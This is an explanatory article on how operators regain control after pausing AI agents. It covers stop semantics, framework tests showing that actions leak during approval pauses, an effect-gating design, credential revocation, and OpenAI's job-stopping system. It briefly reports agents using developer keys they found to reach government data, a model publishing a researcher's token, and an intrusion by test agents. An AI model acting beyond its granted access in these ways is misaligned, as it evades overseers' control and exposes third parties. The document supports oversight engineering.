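# Returning control to human operators after an AI agent is paused

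## What it means to take control back from an agent

An AI agent is an AI model and the software that runs it, which together carry out a task by calling tools such as e-mail, databases or payment systems. Businesses use agents for workflows such as checking, approving and paying an invoice. AI laboratories use them to write code and run experiments. Agents are designed to work largely unsupervised. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes systems that run without continuous human intervention, some of which create sub-agents for parts of a task.

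The operator remains responsible for the work an agent does. She may need to pause the agent because a payment looks wrong or a customer has complained, and then decide what happens next. But a pause command is only a request to software. Whether she has control afterwards depends on what the agent had already started, what it can still do, and whether she knows enough to take over.

### How an agent changes things outside itself

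A language model by itself only writes text. To do anything else, it needs a program around it, called a harness (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*). The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any actions requested in it, sends back the results, and repeats this until the work is done. A tool call is a request from the model to run a tool. A run is one execution of a workflow from start to end, including all its parallel branches and sub-agents.

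An operator's ability to stop an agent need not depend on the agent's cooperation, because the model only produces text and a separate program acts on it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, points out that when a model is asked to send an e-mail, it produces a request, and the program that holds the mail account sends the message. Likewise, text in which a model resists being switched off has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

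The same arrangement also makes stopping harder, because once the harness has passed a request to a bank or a mail server, the instruction is on somebody else's computer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the part of the system the organisation monitors.

An effect is a change that an agent makes outside itself, such as sending a customer an e-mail. Looking up her order is not an effect. Every effect has a commit point, the moment after which the tool that causes it can no longer withdraw it by itself. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop controls in software for building agents, gives the examples of handing off an e-mail for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment (claims money that the customer's bank had only reserved). Preparing the e-mail or asking for permission to send it doesn't count as a commit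 point.

A stop can prevent an action's effect only if it arrives before the commit point. After that, the only option is repair. It is hard for the agent to tell when the commit point has passed, because confirmation comes afterward. For example, a mail server accepts a message before reporting that it has done so. If the run halts between those two steps, the e-mail is on its way, but the agent's software may have no record of it.

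### Pause, cancellation, timeout, shutdown, rollback

People often use these words interchangeably, though they name different operations.

To pause a run is to suspend it so that it can continue later. Frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, commonly tie pausing to approvals. As Khan describes it, when a step requires human input, the framework suspends the run, saves its state as a checkpoint, and continues the run once the decision arrives. When an operator pauses a run on her own initiative, it has no prepared stopping point and may stop anywhere, such as after the agent makes a payment but before the payment is recorded.

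Cancelling is meant to end a run for good, but the command is a message between programs, and the receiving program is not always required to stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the agent's side sends a notification that names the request to cancel. The tool's side should then stop work, but it may ignore the notification if the request is unknown, has already finished, or can't be cancelled. The specification calls such notifications "fire and forget". The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for messages to and from agents, has a similar rule. A receiver that has finished, or that does not cancel, sends its normal response, so the sender can get a completed result after asking to cancel. These rules also apply to single requests, and one run may have several open at a time.

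A timeout requires no decision by anyone at the time. The calling program waits for a set period and then stops waiting. Under the Model Context Protocol, it should also cancel the request, but cancellation may not stop the work, so the only certainty is that the program is no longer waiting for a response.

Shutdown means switching off the software, or cutting it off from the network or the model. Legislators tend to have this operation in mind. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised ordinary organisations to make sure they can halt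 autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting network access and the connection to the model. Unlike a well-made pause, shutdown erases whatever the software held only in memory about the half-finished work.

Rollback means returning to an earlier state, but what is restored depends on who is using the term. In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, it means returning an agent to behaviour known to be good, for instance by reinstating a previous version. To a database administrator, it would mean restoring data. Neither can undo the effect of an e-mail that a customer has already read. The only option then is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier effect without erasing it, such as a refund after a charge.

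### Four moments that look like one

Perez takes the stop button on an escalator as the simplest case of stopping a machine. Somebody presses it, the steps halt, and everyone nearby can see that they have halted. With an agent, the same apparently single event comes apart into four moments:

1. The operator issues the command.
2. The software acknowledges it, usually by changing a label on a screen.
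3. The effects cease. The run is then quiescent: none of its actions is under way and none can still take effect.
4. A person is in charge, who knows where the work stands and can decide what to do with it.

The gaps between these moments can be long. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers uploads a payment file at 13:58 for the bank to process at 17:00. An operator pauses the agent at 14:00, and the screen reads "paused" a second later. The only colleague with authority to recall payments starts her shift at 18:00. The first two moments are a second apart, the third comes three hours later, and the fourth comes at 18:00 at the earliest.

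A "paused" label shows only that the harness has recorded the command to pause. Establishing that the agent's effects have stopped would require confirmation from the bank, the mail server and every sub-agent running on another machine, and the harness may not have checked with any of them. In all three of Joshi's trials on his own harness, interrupting a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. Khan tested six widely used frameworks and found none whose controls fully did what their names imply.

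Silence after a pause does not show that the work has stopped. An opinion piece in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest that a problem is over while connected services still process earlier instructions. Under the Model Context Protocol, silence is normal after a cancellation, because the tool's side should not respond to a cancelled request and the agent's side should ignore any response that arrives late. Software that follows the specification may therefore discard a response confirming that a payment went through. In most systems, the label "pause requested" would be more accurate than "paused".

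Builders can make the "paused" label more reliable. Joshi tested whether his harness would start any more tools or send any more requests to the model after accepting a stop, and it did neither. An operator whose system has passed such tests has reason to read "paused" as "nothing new will start", but can't assume from them that anything already started has stopped.

The fourth moment depends on organisation as much as on software. When a company's agent comes built into a vendor's software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the company's own chief information officer gets to press the button. The British advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine, calls for naming who is responsible for agents. The third moment can also occur without the fourth. Perez reports that in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing the source, and that OpenAI did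 not trace the intrusion to its own test agents until four days later.

### Five conditions for the return of control

The four moments describe an order of events. An operator who wants to know whether control has come back to her needs conditions that she can check. There are five:

1. The run is quiescent. This covers parallel branches and sub-agents, and also jobs that wait in other companies' queues.
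2. The agent cannot act. A quiescent run can start up again, because a timer fires or a colleague presses "resume". Ruling this out takes revocation, the withdrawal of the permissions, credentials or model access with which the agent acts.
3. The operator knows the state of the work: which effects happened, which did not, and which remain uncertain. Uncertainty is a legitimate entry. After a crash, Joshi's harness marks a tool call whose result it lost as "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which is far more useful than a guess.
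4. The operator knows the hold reasons. A hold is a recorded block that keeps a run from continuing until a stated condition is met, and its reason says why someone placed it, who that was, and what would release it. Stop commands often carry little of this. The Model Context Protocol makes the reason for a cancellation optional, and a bare keystroke has no room for one.
5. A named operator has accepted charge and can act. She needs access to the systems involved and the authority to decide.

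This division is the reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. Existing texts cover parts of it. The passage of the European Union's AI Act that Perez quotes requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, but it does not define "safe". Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, but none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

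On the technical side, Khan is more exact. His contract for a stop has four clauses, which apply to the effects that the controls are meant to govern:

- Nothing takes effect between a pause and the human decision.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Each action happens at most once, even after a resume.
- Nothing lands after the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout.

That nearly defines the first condition and includes part of the third. By design, it does not cover whether the person decides well or in time.

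The second condition, that the agent can't act, is not enough by itself to give people control. If a workflow has money in transit and no one is responsible for it, neither people nor the agent control it. The objection that five conditions are too many has some merit, because operators often have to act before all five hold. An operator who sees a wrong payment pending should telephone the bank at once rather than wait for the run to become quiescent. It helps her to know that the situation can still change while she works on it.

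### A refund, paused midway

In a hypothetical case, a customer-service agent at an online shop is handling a 180-dollar refund. The agent has to pay the refund through the shop's payment provider, then e-mail the customer that the money is on its way, and then update the shop's ledger. Midway through, the operator sees something that worries her and presses pause, and a second later the screen shows "paused".

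She cannot yet answer any of these questions:

- Has the payment provider paid out the 180 dollars, is it still processing the request, or did the request never arrive?
- Has the customer received an e-mail about money that may not be coming?
- Does the ledger agree with the payment provider's records?
- Is any part of the run still active, such as an automatic retry or a sub-agent?
- Does the agent still hold working credentials for the payment system, and could a timer or a colleague restart it?
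- If she lets the run continue, will it pick up at the next step or pay the refund a second time?
- Is her pause the only thing holding the refund, or has someone else blocked it too, perhaps for a fraud check, and who may lift that block?
- If the refund turns out to be a mistake, which of the three steps can she reverse, and which can she only make up for?
- Can she get into the payment system herself, does she have the authority to decide about this refund, and does anybody else believe that they are already dealing with it?

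## What a pause command stops and what keeps running

When the operator at the online shop pressed pause, she couldn't tell whether any part of the refund was still running. That depends on how the command reaches the code that does the work. In cooperative stopping, the program periodically checks for a stop request and halts itself at the next suitable point. In forced stopping, something outside the program halts it at whatever point it has reached.

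### Safe points and forced stops

Cooperative stopping needs safe points, moments when no action is half done. A natural safe point in an agent's loop comes after the model produces its tool calls and before the harness runs them. TanStack's *Lifecycle Boundaries*, the documentation of a toolkit for web developers, describes this point with the words "Nothing has executed". The toolkit also offers pause points before and after the model writes. Strands Agents, another toolkit, lets developers attach their own code to several events in the loop but allows an interruption only at the one just before a tool call.

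An agent that waits for a safe point before pausing may stop late. If the operator pauses it one second into a twenty-minute data export, the export still runs to the end. If the tool hangs, the agent never reaches a safe point and doesn't pause. Developers can put extra checks inside long tools, say after every hundred records, but they have to write each check and find a place where leaving the work incomplete does no harm.

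A forced stop kills the process, switches off the machine or cuts its connections. It is fast and works even on a frozen program. But it can leave half-finished work, such as a refund that the agent's software never recorded or a ledger with only one of two matching entries. It also works only on computers that the operator controls.

Software that manages servers commonly combines the two methods by asking a program to stop, waiting for a set period and then killing it. For an agent that handles money, the waiting period should be long enough for a payment call to return its result. If that result is lost, the operator later has to find out whether the payment went through.

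The approval pauses in agent frameworks are mostly cooperative. In LangChain's LangGraph framework, for example, the developer calls a function named "interrupt" at the point where the agent should wait. According to LangChain, the function raises an exception, which breaks off the current piece of code and travels upwards until some other code handles it. The runtime, the part of the framework that schedules the work, catches the exception, saves the state and waits indefinitely for an answer.

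Developers can easily break the pause by accident. They often wrap a tool in code that catches every error, so that one failure doesn't crash the agent. LangChain warns against wrapping an interrupt this way, because the wrapper would also catch the pause signal and keep it from reaching the runtime.

### What Khan tested

Khan measured whether the stop controls in such frameworks do what an operator would expect, which to his knowledge nobody had done across frameworks before. The four clauses of his contract match the controls that frameworks offer. B1 covers approval, B2 rejection, B3 resumption, and B4 cancellation and timeouts. He judges all four at the commit point, so a tool that keeps computing after a cancellation does not violate B4 as long as nothing leaves it. The clauses only prohibit behavior, so a system that held every action forever would satisfy them all.

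None of these clauses is a written guarantee in any framework. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from the documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing "graph execution", meaning the whole workflow rather than one branch. He also points to an open issue in which a LangGraph maintainer tracks the lack of a proper barrier when several approvals are pending at once. He calls the result a contract mismatch and leaves it to the maintainers to say which behaviours are bugs.

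The framework tests use ordinary functions in place of an AI model's decisions. For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could expose a failure. Each simulated tool writes one line to a log at the moment when a real tool would pass its commit point. He defined beforehand what would count as a violation, so every test has a yes-or-no result. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments. Engineers can use the same method to check their own company's agent in an afternoon by placing a harmless logging tool next to an approval, triggering the approval, and checking the log before they answer the approval request.

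The six frameworks cover four different ways of scheduling parallel work and two programming languages. This is what Khan found for approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts:

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Tool at work when the run is cancelled | Tool at work when a timeout fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Takes effect | Can take effect afterwards | Takes effect afterwards |
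| LlamaIndex Workflows | Takes effect | Can take effect afterwards | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Takes effect | Can take effect afterwards | Takes effect afterwards |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Takes effect | Can take effect afterwards | No late effect; refuses timeouts on tools it can't cancel |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Can take effect afterwards | Reports the timeout only after the effect |
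| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Takes effect | Takes effect afterwards | Takes effect afterwards |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let a parallel action go ahead during the pause. The JavaScript version of LangGraph is a port of the Python one, so the five represent only four independent designs. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. Khan does not count that as a failed pause, because CrewAI does not pause before the tool runs. However, an operator cannot use this feedback step to prevent the action.

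If the approval pause fails and an action takes effect before the operator sees the request, she can no longer prevent it by rejecting it. Two of the six frameworks repeated an effect in the resumption tests, which concern the saving of state.

### How the e-mail leaves while the payment waits

Suppose the shop's developer, to save time, lets the payment and the e-mail run side by side instead of one after the other. The payment needs the operator's approval. The e-mail has no approval of its own, because the developer thinks of it as part of the refund. LangGraph divides a workflow into steps and runs everything within one step in parallel, so this happens:

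1. The runtime starts the payment branch and the e-mail branch in the same step.
2. The payment branch reaches the approval call. The call raises its exception, and the payment branch halts.
3. The e-mail branch is a separate task, and the exception doesn't touch it. It hands the message to the mail server and so passes its commit point.
4. The step is now over. The runtime saves the state, starts no further step and returns control to the program that launched the run.
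5. That program shows the operator a request for approval.
6. She rejects the refund. No money moves, but the customer has an e-mail announcing 180 dollars.

The operator can't avoid this by deciding quickly, because the e-mail is sent before the question appears on her screen. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, with twenty repetitions at each setting, and the parallel action took effect every time. In another demonstration he replaced the simulated tool with a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection. That gap was just the delay he had scripted for the person's decision.

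A test that somebody designs to expose a failure may be untypical, so Khan also had a program generate 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had between three and eight tasks, exactly one approval at a random place, and one to three tasks with effects. The rest only read data. He sorted the effects by their position relative to the approval:

- Of the effects in the same step as the approval, 577 out of 577 happened during the pause.
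- Of the effects on parallel branches that LangGraph had scheduled for a later step, 0 out of 331 did.
- Of the effects downstream of the approval, 0 out of 363 did.

These figures have no randomness left in them. In LangGraph, a pause prevents the next step from starting but does not stop the current step, much as an interruption did in Joshi's harness. This helps operators somewhat, because an engineer can look at a workflow diagram and list in advance the actions that an approval pause will miss. The list is valid only for LangGraph, because Khan did not run the random workflows on any other framework.

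### Cancellation and timeouts

Developers choose where an approval pause goes, but a cancellation or timeout can arrive while a tool is running. Much of what happens next depends on the tool's code.

Python programs often run a slow tool on a worker thread, which runs alongside the main program so that everything else can continue. When the operator cancels, the framework can stop waiting for the thread, but Python provides no safe way to kill it. The screen shows the run as cancelled, but the thread keeps working and issues the refund some seconds later. This happened in all five Python frameworks. LlamaIndex's own cancel command raises an error inside the workflow but doesn't affect the worker thread.

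Khan also tested an asynchronous version of the tool, which gives up control whenever it has to wait. Python can cancel the tool at one of those waiting points, and it stopped cleanly in all three Python frameworks where he tested it. The same logic failed in LangGraph.js because JavaScript can notify a program that its work has been aborted but can't interrupt a "promise", the standard JavaScript object for representing unfinished work.

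Two tools with the same name and purpose may respond to "cancel" in opposite ways because one programmer chose a worker thread. An operator can't see this difference from her screen.

The frameworks handle timeouts differently, which suggests that the failures are avoidable. In LlamaIndex, no action took effect after the deadline. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error if a developer tries to attach its built-in timeout to a tool that it couldn't cancel, so the problem is caught while the agent is being built and never reaches the operator. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool has finished, then reports a timeout even though the action has taken place. LangGraph's Python version and the Microsoft framework had no timeout for whole runs in the releases that Khan tested, so he set the deadline in the surrounding program, as developers commonly do. That program reported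 the timeout, and the action took effect afterwards.

A "timed out" message is therefore a poor reason to start a payment again. Khan ranks cancellation and timeout failures below the approval leak because they usually expose only the action in progress, whereas the leak defeats the purpose of asking for approval. But users have encountered such failures. In public issue trackers, he found reports of a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after it was cancelled and a LangGraph sub-workflow that did not respond to a cancellation.

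### How often the conditions arise

The leak occurs only when two things happen in the same step. In some workflows the developer arranges this, and in others the model causes it by requesting several tools in a single reply. Khan measured how often models do so using ten tasks he designed, each offering one consequential tool and two harmless lookups, and ran every task 100 times per model. GPT-4o requested the consequential tool and a lookup together in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 4%. DeepSeek V4-flash never did in 975 runs. Llama 3.3 hardly ever did through one intermediary service but did in 8% of usable runs through another provider, so the rate depends partly on the service connecting the model to the user.

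He then connected live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks that had triggered the pattern most. Without extra protection, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an effect during the approval pause: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 of 300 with Llama 3.3, 26 of 300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none of 300 with DeepSeek's model. When he repeated the GPT-4o runs on two other frameworks, 121 of 300 leaked on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

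Khan's test program put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the branch beside it. That layout guarantees a leak whenever a model calls the consequential tool together with another one, and a leak occurred in all 215 such cases. If the approval had been on the consequential action itself, that action would have waited and only the harmless lookups would have run. The 215 runs confirm that the mechanism works with real models and show how often four models combined tool calls on three provocative tasks. They don't measure what share of refunds would go through without approval in a sensibly configured shop.

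Khan's further tests suggest that the everyday rate is low. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations written by other researchers, and recorded 431 replies that contained tool calls. Replies that called several tools at once nearly always contained only lookups. Seventy-one replies contained a call for a change that would need approval, and none of these also contained a lookup. Claude never combined two changes in one reply, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 such replies. This pattern is more worrying because both calls have consequences and someone may have required approval for only one.

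The result is different when a task consists of two independent actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five such jobs, including deploying software and notifying the team, and it asked for both actions in a single reply in all 500 runs. He deliberately chose jobs with two independent actions, so this isn't an everyday rate either. But jobs like these, such as issuing a refund and messaging the customer, are common. In tau-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes.

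The gap seems real but often latent. On most customer-service tasks it stays closed because of how current models tend to behave, and a vendor can change that behavior in the next model update without telling anyone who relies on it. Khan collected thirteen public reports from users of failed stop controls, five of them about parallel approvals, and none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. This may be because it rarely happens, or because operators blame the tool or never find out.

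The study is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, who also built the remedy he evaluates. He has prepared his test code and logs for reviewers, which makes the framework results easy to check. The model results will go out of date sooner, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and newer models may combine requests more or less often. The framework tests don't depend on any model, though a new framework release can change their results.

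### The case for letting branches run

Parallel branches keep one slow task from holding up the others. If a manager takes two hours to approve a payment, the agent should still be able to look up ten addresses in the meantime. Khan agrees that, in general, branches should not block each other, and writes that an operator expects only the action she has put behind an approval to wait for her.

That expectation doesn't cover the cases in his tests, however, where the action is on a branch parallel to the approval. A framework's maintainers could reply that nobody asked for that action to wait, which is a reasonable answer for an engineer who knows how the scheduler works. It is less convincing for an operator who reads on the screen that the run has paused and can't see there that only one branch has.

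LangChain has since made the choice explicit by offering two modes in its ready-made approval component, described in *Human-in-the-Loop*. In the default "batched" mode, the component inspects the model's reply before any tool runs, puts all the calls that need review into one request, and waits. Nothing from that reply takes effect until the decisions are in. In "per-call" mode, each call that needs review pauses separately as it starts. In the documentation's example of a reply with three calls, two wait for approval, and the third, which only reads data, "runs right away".

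Khan had found no framework that documented this behaviour for approval pauses, so the per-call description is an improvement. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. A company that unknowingly relies on batched mode could find after upgrading that calls that need no review no longer wait for those that do. In LangChain's JavaScript reference, *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the component intercepts calls before tools run, but tools that need no approval "execute immediately without interruption". The reference leaves unclear which rule applies when both kinds of call arrive together, though a test with a logging tool would show this.

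The same documentation contains two warnings that bear on whether a rejection counts:

- Developers can attach a condition to an approval, for instance that only refunds above 100 dollars need one. The software evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. If the answer has changed to "no approval needed", the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection.
- In per-call mode, a reviewer can send several decisions at once. If one of them is invalid, the tools for the others can run while the screen still lists them as pending. A reviewer who then answers again runs them twice.

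LangChain tells developers how to avoid both problems. An operator who knows about them has a reason to check the payment system after a rejection instead of relying on the list of pending approvals.

### Sequence, leak or gate

Khan shows that the choice between these behaviours is unavoidable under two assumptions. The first is that branches within a step can run at the same time and that each can complete its effects independently. The second is that an approval suspends only its own branch, and that the decision cannot arrive until the step hands control back to the program that can ask a person.

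A step may contain an approval on one branch and an action with an effect on another. The action can reach its commit point before anyone has decided, and unless something delays it, its effect will happen before the decision. The delay must come from either the step's own schedule or a component outside that schedule. If the schedule delays the action, every branch with an effect waits for the approval, so the branches run in sequence. An outside component, which Khan calls an admission point, has to examine each effect just before it happens and either hold it or let it proceed.

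So a designer can run the branches in sequence, accept leaks, or check every effect at a gate. The argument is simple, and Khan doesn't present it as a formal impossibility theorem, but it rules out some other remedies. Neither a faster pause button nor a clearer approval screen prevents the leaks. Saving the run's state more often doesn't either, and Khan saw the same leak in Temporal, a platform built to save that state. LangChain's batched mode is the sequential option, at least within a single reply of the model. It is somewhat slower, but it may be the best of the three options for a shop that handles a few hundred refunds a day.

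Khan's own answer is a gate called SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the agent framework. Before a tool does anything with consequences, a wrapper around it submits the run's identity, a key that identifies the particular effect, and a note on whether it needs approval. The gate then works through a fixed list:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
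3. If somebody has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. If the shop marks both the payment and the e-mail as needing approval, both wait, whichever branch they come from. A worker thread can keep running after a cancellation, but the gate rejects its refund when the thread submits it. Lookups don't pass through the gate, so they continue, which preserves most of the benefit of parallel branches. However, they may return information that the pending decision will make out of date.

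Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with every effect routed through the gate, and none leaked. This is expected, because the gate holds every effect until someone approves it. The gate must also let the right effects through, and in twenty tau-bench conversations with automatic approval, it released all twenty changes that the agent submitted and added about one millisecond to each. That sample is small, but stronger support comes from mathematical checks of the gate's logic and from twelve million randomised operations, on which the program and its formal model agreed. During development, these checks uncovered two errors that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could make the gate release the same effect twice.

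### Every effect has to pass the gate

All of this holds only if every effect goes through the gate. This principle, called complete mediation, has been known in computer security for half a century. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder's list of design principles, where it means that the system checks every access to every object. Tallam extends it to agents by placing checks at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. The system could pause the agent at any of these points or intervene in another way, such as by narrowing its permissions. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees but acknowledges not formally proving them, and Khan likewise acknowledges that he assumes complete mediation for his gate.

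The wrapper is just 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool in a company's software that can change something is harder. If the shop's developer wraps the payment tool but forgets an old function that sends e-mails, the function will keep sending them during every pause, and nobody will get an error message.

The operating system can make this silent failure visible. Khan ran tools in an environment where the gate was the only network address they could reach. A forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to contact the outside world, and somebody has to fix it. Network restrictions don't stop a tool from writing to a shared folder that another program acts on, so such tools also need limits on file access and communication between programs. Khan demonstrated those limits too, but his methods work only on Linux. He couldn't examine agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers,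 because outsiders can't instrument them. Operators of those agents have to ask the vendor or test from outside.

Both Khan and Tallam want such controls to fail closed, so that no effects happen while the gate is down. This is usually right for payments. But it means that a gate failure can also halt the business, so a company should decide beforehand who will be called if that happens.

Three limits of the gate matter to an operator. First, it holds only actions that someone has marked as needing approval, so an e-mail marked as harmless would still go out while a payment is suspended. Second, it has commands to decide on an effect and to cancel or close a run, but Khan describes none that suspends a whole run until further notice. An operator who wants to be able to pause a run herself therefore needs all the consequential tools marked for approval in advance, so that she can withhold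 her decisions. Third, the gate can't call back what it has released. If it released the refund just before she cancelled, the request may be on its way to the payment provider with no answer yet, and she has to check there to find out what happened.

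## Revoking the agent's ability to act

Khan's gate controls one effect at a time, and the agent keeps its passwords throughout. Revocation takes away those passwords and everything else the agent uses to act. But the revocation has to reach other computers, some of which belong to other companies, and they don't all act on it at once.

### What an agent acts with

Even the agent that handles refunds has several kinds of access, and revoking one leaves the others in place. In the table, an API key is a long password that one program uses to identify itself to another. A session is a login that stays open, and a delegated token is a pass that lets the agent act for a person or company.

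| What the agent acts with | What revoking it stops | What can stay alive |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | New decisions and new tool calls | Tool calls that the harness already has, automatic retries, any other model the program can reach |
| Tool credentials, such as an API key for the payment provider | New requests made with that key | Requests that the provider has accepted, and every other tool |
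| Open sessions | Further use of that login | Sessions on other machines. A password change alone often leaves open sessions running |
| Delegated tokens | New requests made with the token, once the service learns of the change | Tokens that the service checks without asking anyone, until they expire |
| Scheduled jobs | Future starts | A job that has already begun, or a copy of the schedule in another system |
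| Sub-agents | Further work by the sub-agents that the operator can find | Sub-agents with credentials of their own, and whatever they have started |

Cutting off the model prevents new decisions about what to do next, but the harness can keep acting for a while without it, so this measure is less complete than it looks. If the model's last reply included calls for both a refund and an e-mail, the harness can still run both. A retry that a developer wrote as a simple loop can also run without the model.

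Revoking the payment key covers that case, though only for payments. If the shop uses the same key for the agent, its website and its bookkeeping software, revoking it stops all three, and an operator who knows this will hesitate. A key that belongs to one agent, or better still to one run, is much easier to revoke. The operator should also make sure she has her own login at the payment provider before she revokes the agent's key. Otherwise she may lose her only way to check whether the refund went through.

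Revocation works only on credentials that somebody knows about. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI confirmed in September. In one, its agents used developer keys they had found online to access US Census Bureau data. Revoking the agents' own credentials wouldn't have affected those keys. In the other, an internal model published a researcher's access token in a public repository, and others could have used the token even after OpenAI stopped the model. After a serious incident, the company has to replace every credential the agent could have read, including those nobody meant it to use.

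### Why revocation takes time

Many business tools grant access through OAuth, a set of internet standards that lets one program use an account at another service without knowing the password. An authorization server, run by the service or on its behalf, issues an access token, which the agent's software attaches to each request. Access tokens usually expire fairly soon, so the server often also issues a refresh token, which is used only to get new access tokens.

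RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013), defines how to withdraw either kind. The program that holds the token sends it to a special address at the authorization server. The server checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it. For an operator who wants to stop an agent, the details matter:

- The server must be able to revoke refresh tokens. The standard only recommends that it can revoke access tokens as well.
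- When the server revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same authorisation, if it supports that. The reverse is optional. Someone who revokes only the access token may find that the agent's software has fetched a new one seconds later.
- The server reports success even for a token that it doesn't recognise, on the grounds that the program couldn't do anything useful with an error. A mistyped token therefore produces the same response as a real revocation.
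- If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program has to assume that the token still exists.

The standard also has the agent's own software make the request. An operator who doesn't trust that software, or can't reach it because it has frozen, needs to use an administrator's page on the service itself. It helps to check beforehand whether the service has one.

RFC 7009 states that invalidation is immediate, but acknowledges that in practice notice of it may reach some servers before others. How much this matters depends on the design of the token. A self-contained token carries its permissions, expiry time and a digital signature. The payment service can check the signature without contacting the server that issued the token. This is fast, but the check doesn't show whether anyone has revoked the token. If the token lasts an hour and the operator revokes it after ten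 minutes, it can keep working for another fifty.

The alternative is a token that is just a reference number. The payment service can't read any permissions from it and has to query the authorization server. RFC 7662, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (2015), standardises this query. The payment service submits the token, and the response must contain an "active" field that is either true or false. For an inactive token, the server should include nothing else, not even the reason, to avoid revealing too much to outsiders. The response is therefore the same whether the operator revoked the token because of suspected fraud or it expired overnight, so the company has to record the reason somewhere else.

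Asking about every request takes time and creates traffic, so RFC 7662 permits the payment service to cache an answer and reuse it for a while. The standard notes that a revoked token may keep working until the cached answer expires. With a five-minute cache, the agent may have up to five more minutes. RFC 7662 suggests that highly sensitive systems turn caching off. RFC 7009 offers a different compromise, which is to use short-lived access tokens. A token that lasts five minutes can keep working for at most five minutes after it is revoked, provided that the refresh token has been revoked too.

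None of this stops a request that another system has already accepted. A service normally checks a token when the request arrives, and not again when it carries out the work. The bank in the earlier example received the payment file at 13:58, so revoking the agent's access at 14:00 doesn't prevent the payments at 17:00, and someone has to ask the bank to recall the file.

### The time to a real stop

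These delays come on top of the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. The whole interval, starting from the first unwanted action, is a sum:

Time to a real stop = detection + decision + propagation + completion of actions under way

Detection lasts until a person notices that something is wrong or a monitoring program flags it. Decision lasts until someone orders the stop or a prewritten rule triggers it. Propagation is the time the stop order takes to reach every place that could still let the agent act. Completion is the time actions already under way take to finish.

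An agent usually has several tools, each with its own delays, and the run is quiescent only when the slowest tool is. Suppose the payment provider stops accepting the agent's key one minute after the operator revokes it, but needs three hours to process a refund it accepted during that minute. The mail token is self-contained and works for another fifty minutes, and each e-mail takes seconds to send. E-mails can then go out for about fifty minutes after the decision to revoke, but a refund can take effect up to 181 minutes after it, which is when the run becomes quiescent.

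If tool *i* has propagation time *pᵢ* and completion time *cᵢ*, the last two terms of the sum together equal the largest value of *pᵢ* + *cᵢ* among the tools. An operator who doesn't know which delays belong to the same tool can add the longest propagation time to the longest completion time. In the example this gives 230 minutes, an overestimate that errs on the safe side.

The total delay also gives a rough idea of the damage. An agent that issues a refund every twenty seconds will issue ninety if someone spends half an hour deciding whether to stop it, and three more if the revocation then takes a minute to propagate.

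### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for making propagation short in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that keeps track of every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can stop any of them. The service works through the inference engines, the programs that run the models on OpenAI's chips. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a Spanish-language report on the system, sets out how it works:

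1. When a job starts, its code asks Control Room for a job identifier. If a model in the job acts as an agent, OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If so, it produces the output.
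4. If something looks wrong, Control Room receives an order to stop the job. The order can come from a monitor, which is another model that reviews everything the model in training does.
5. Control Room marks the job as terminated. Every engine then refuses its requests, whichever model the job asks for.

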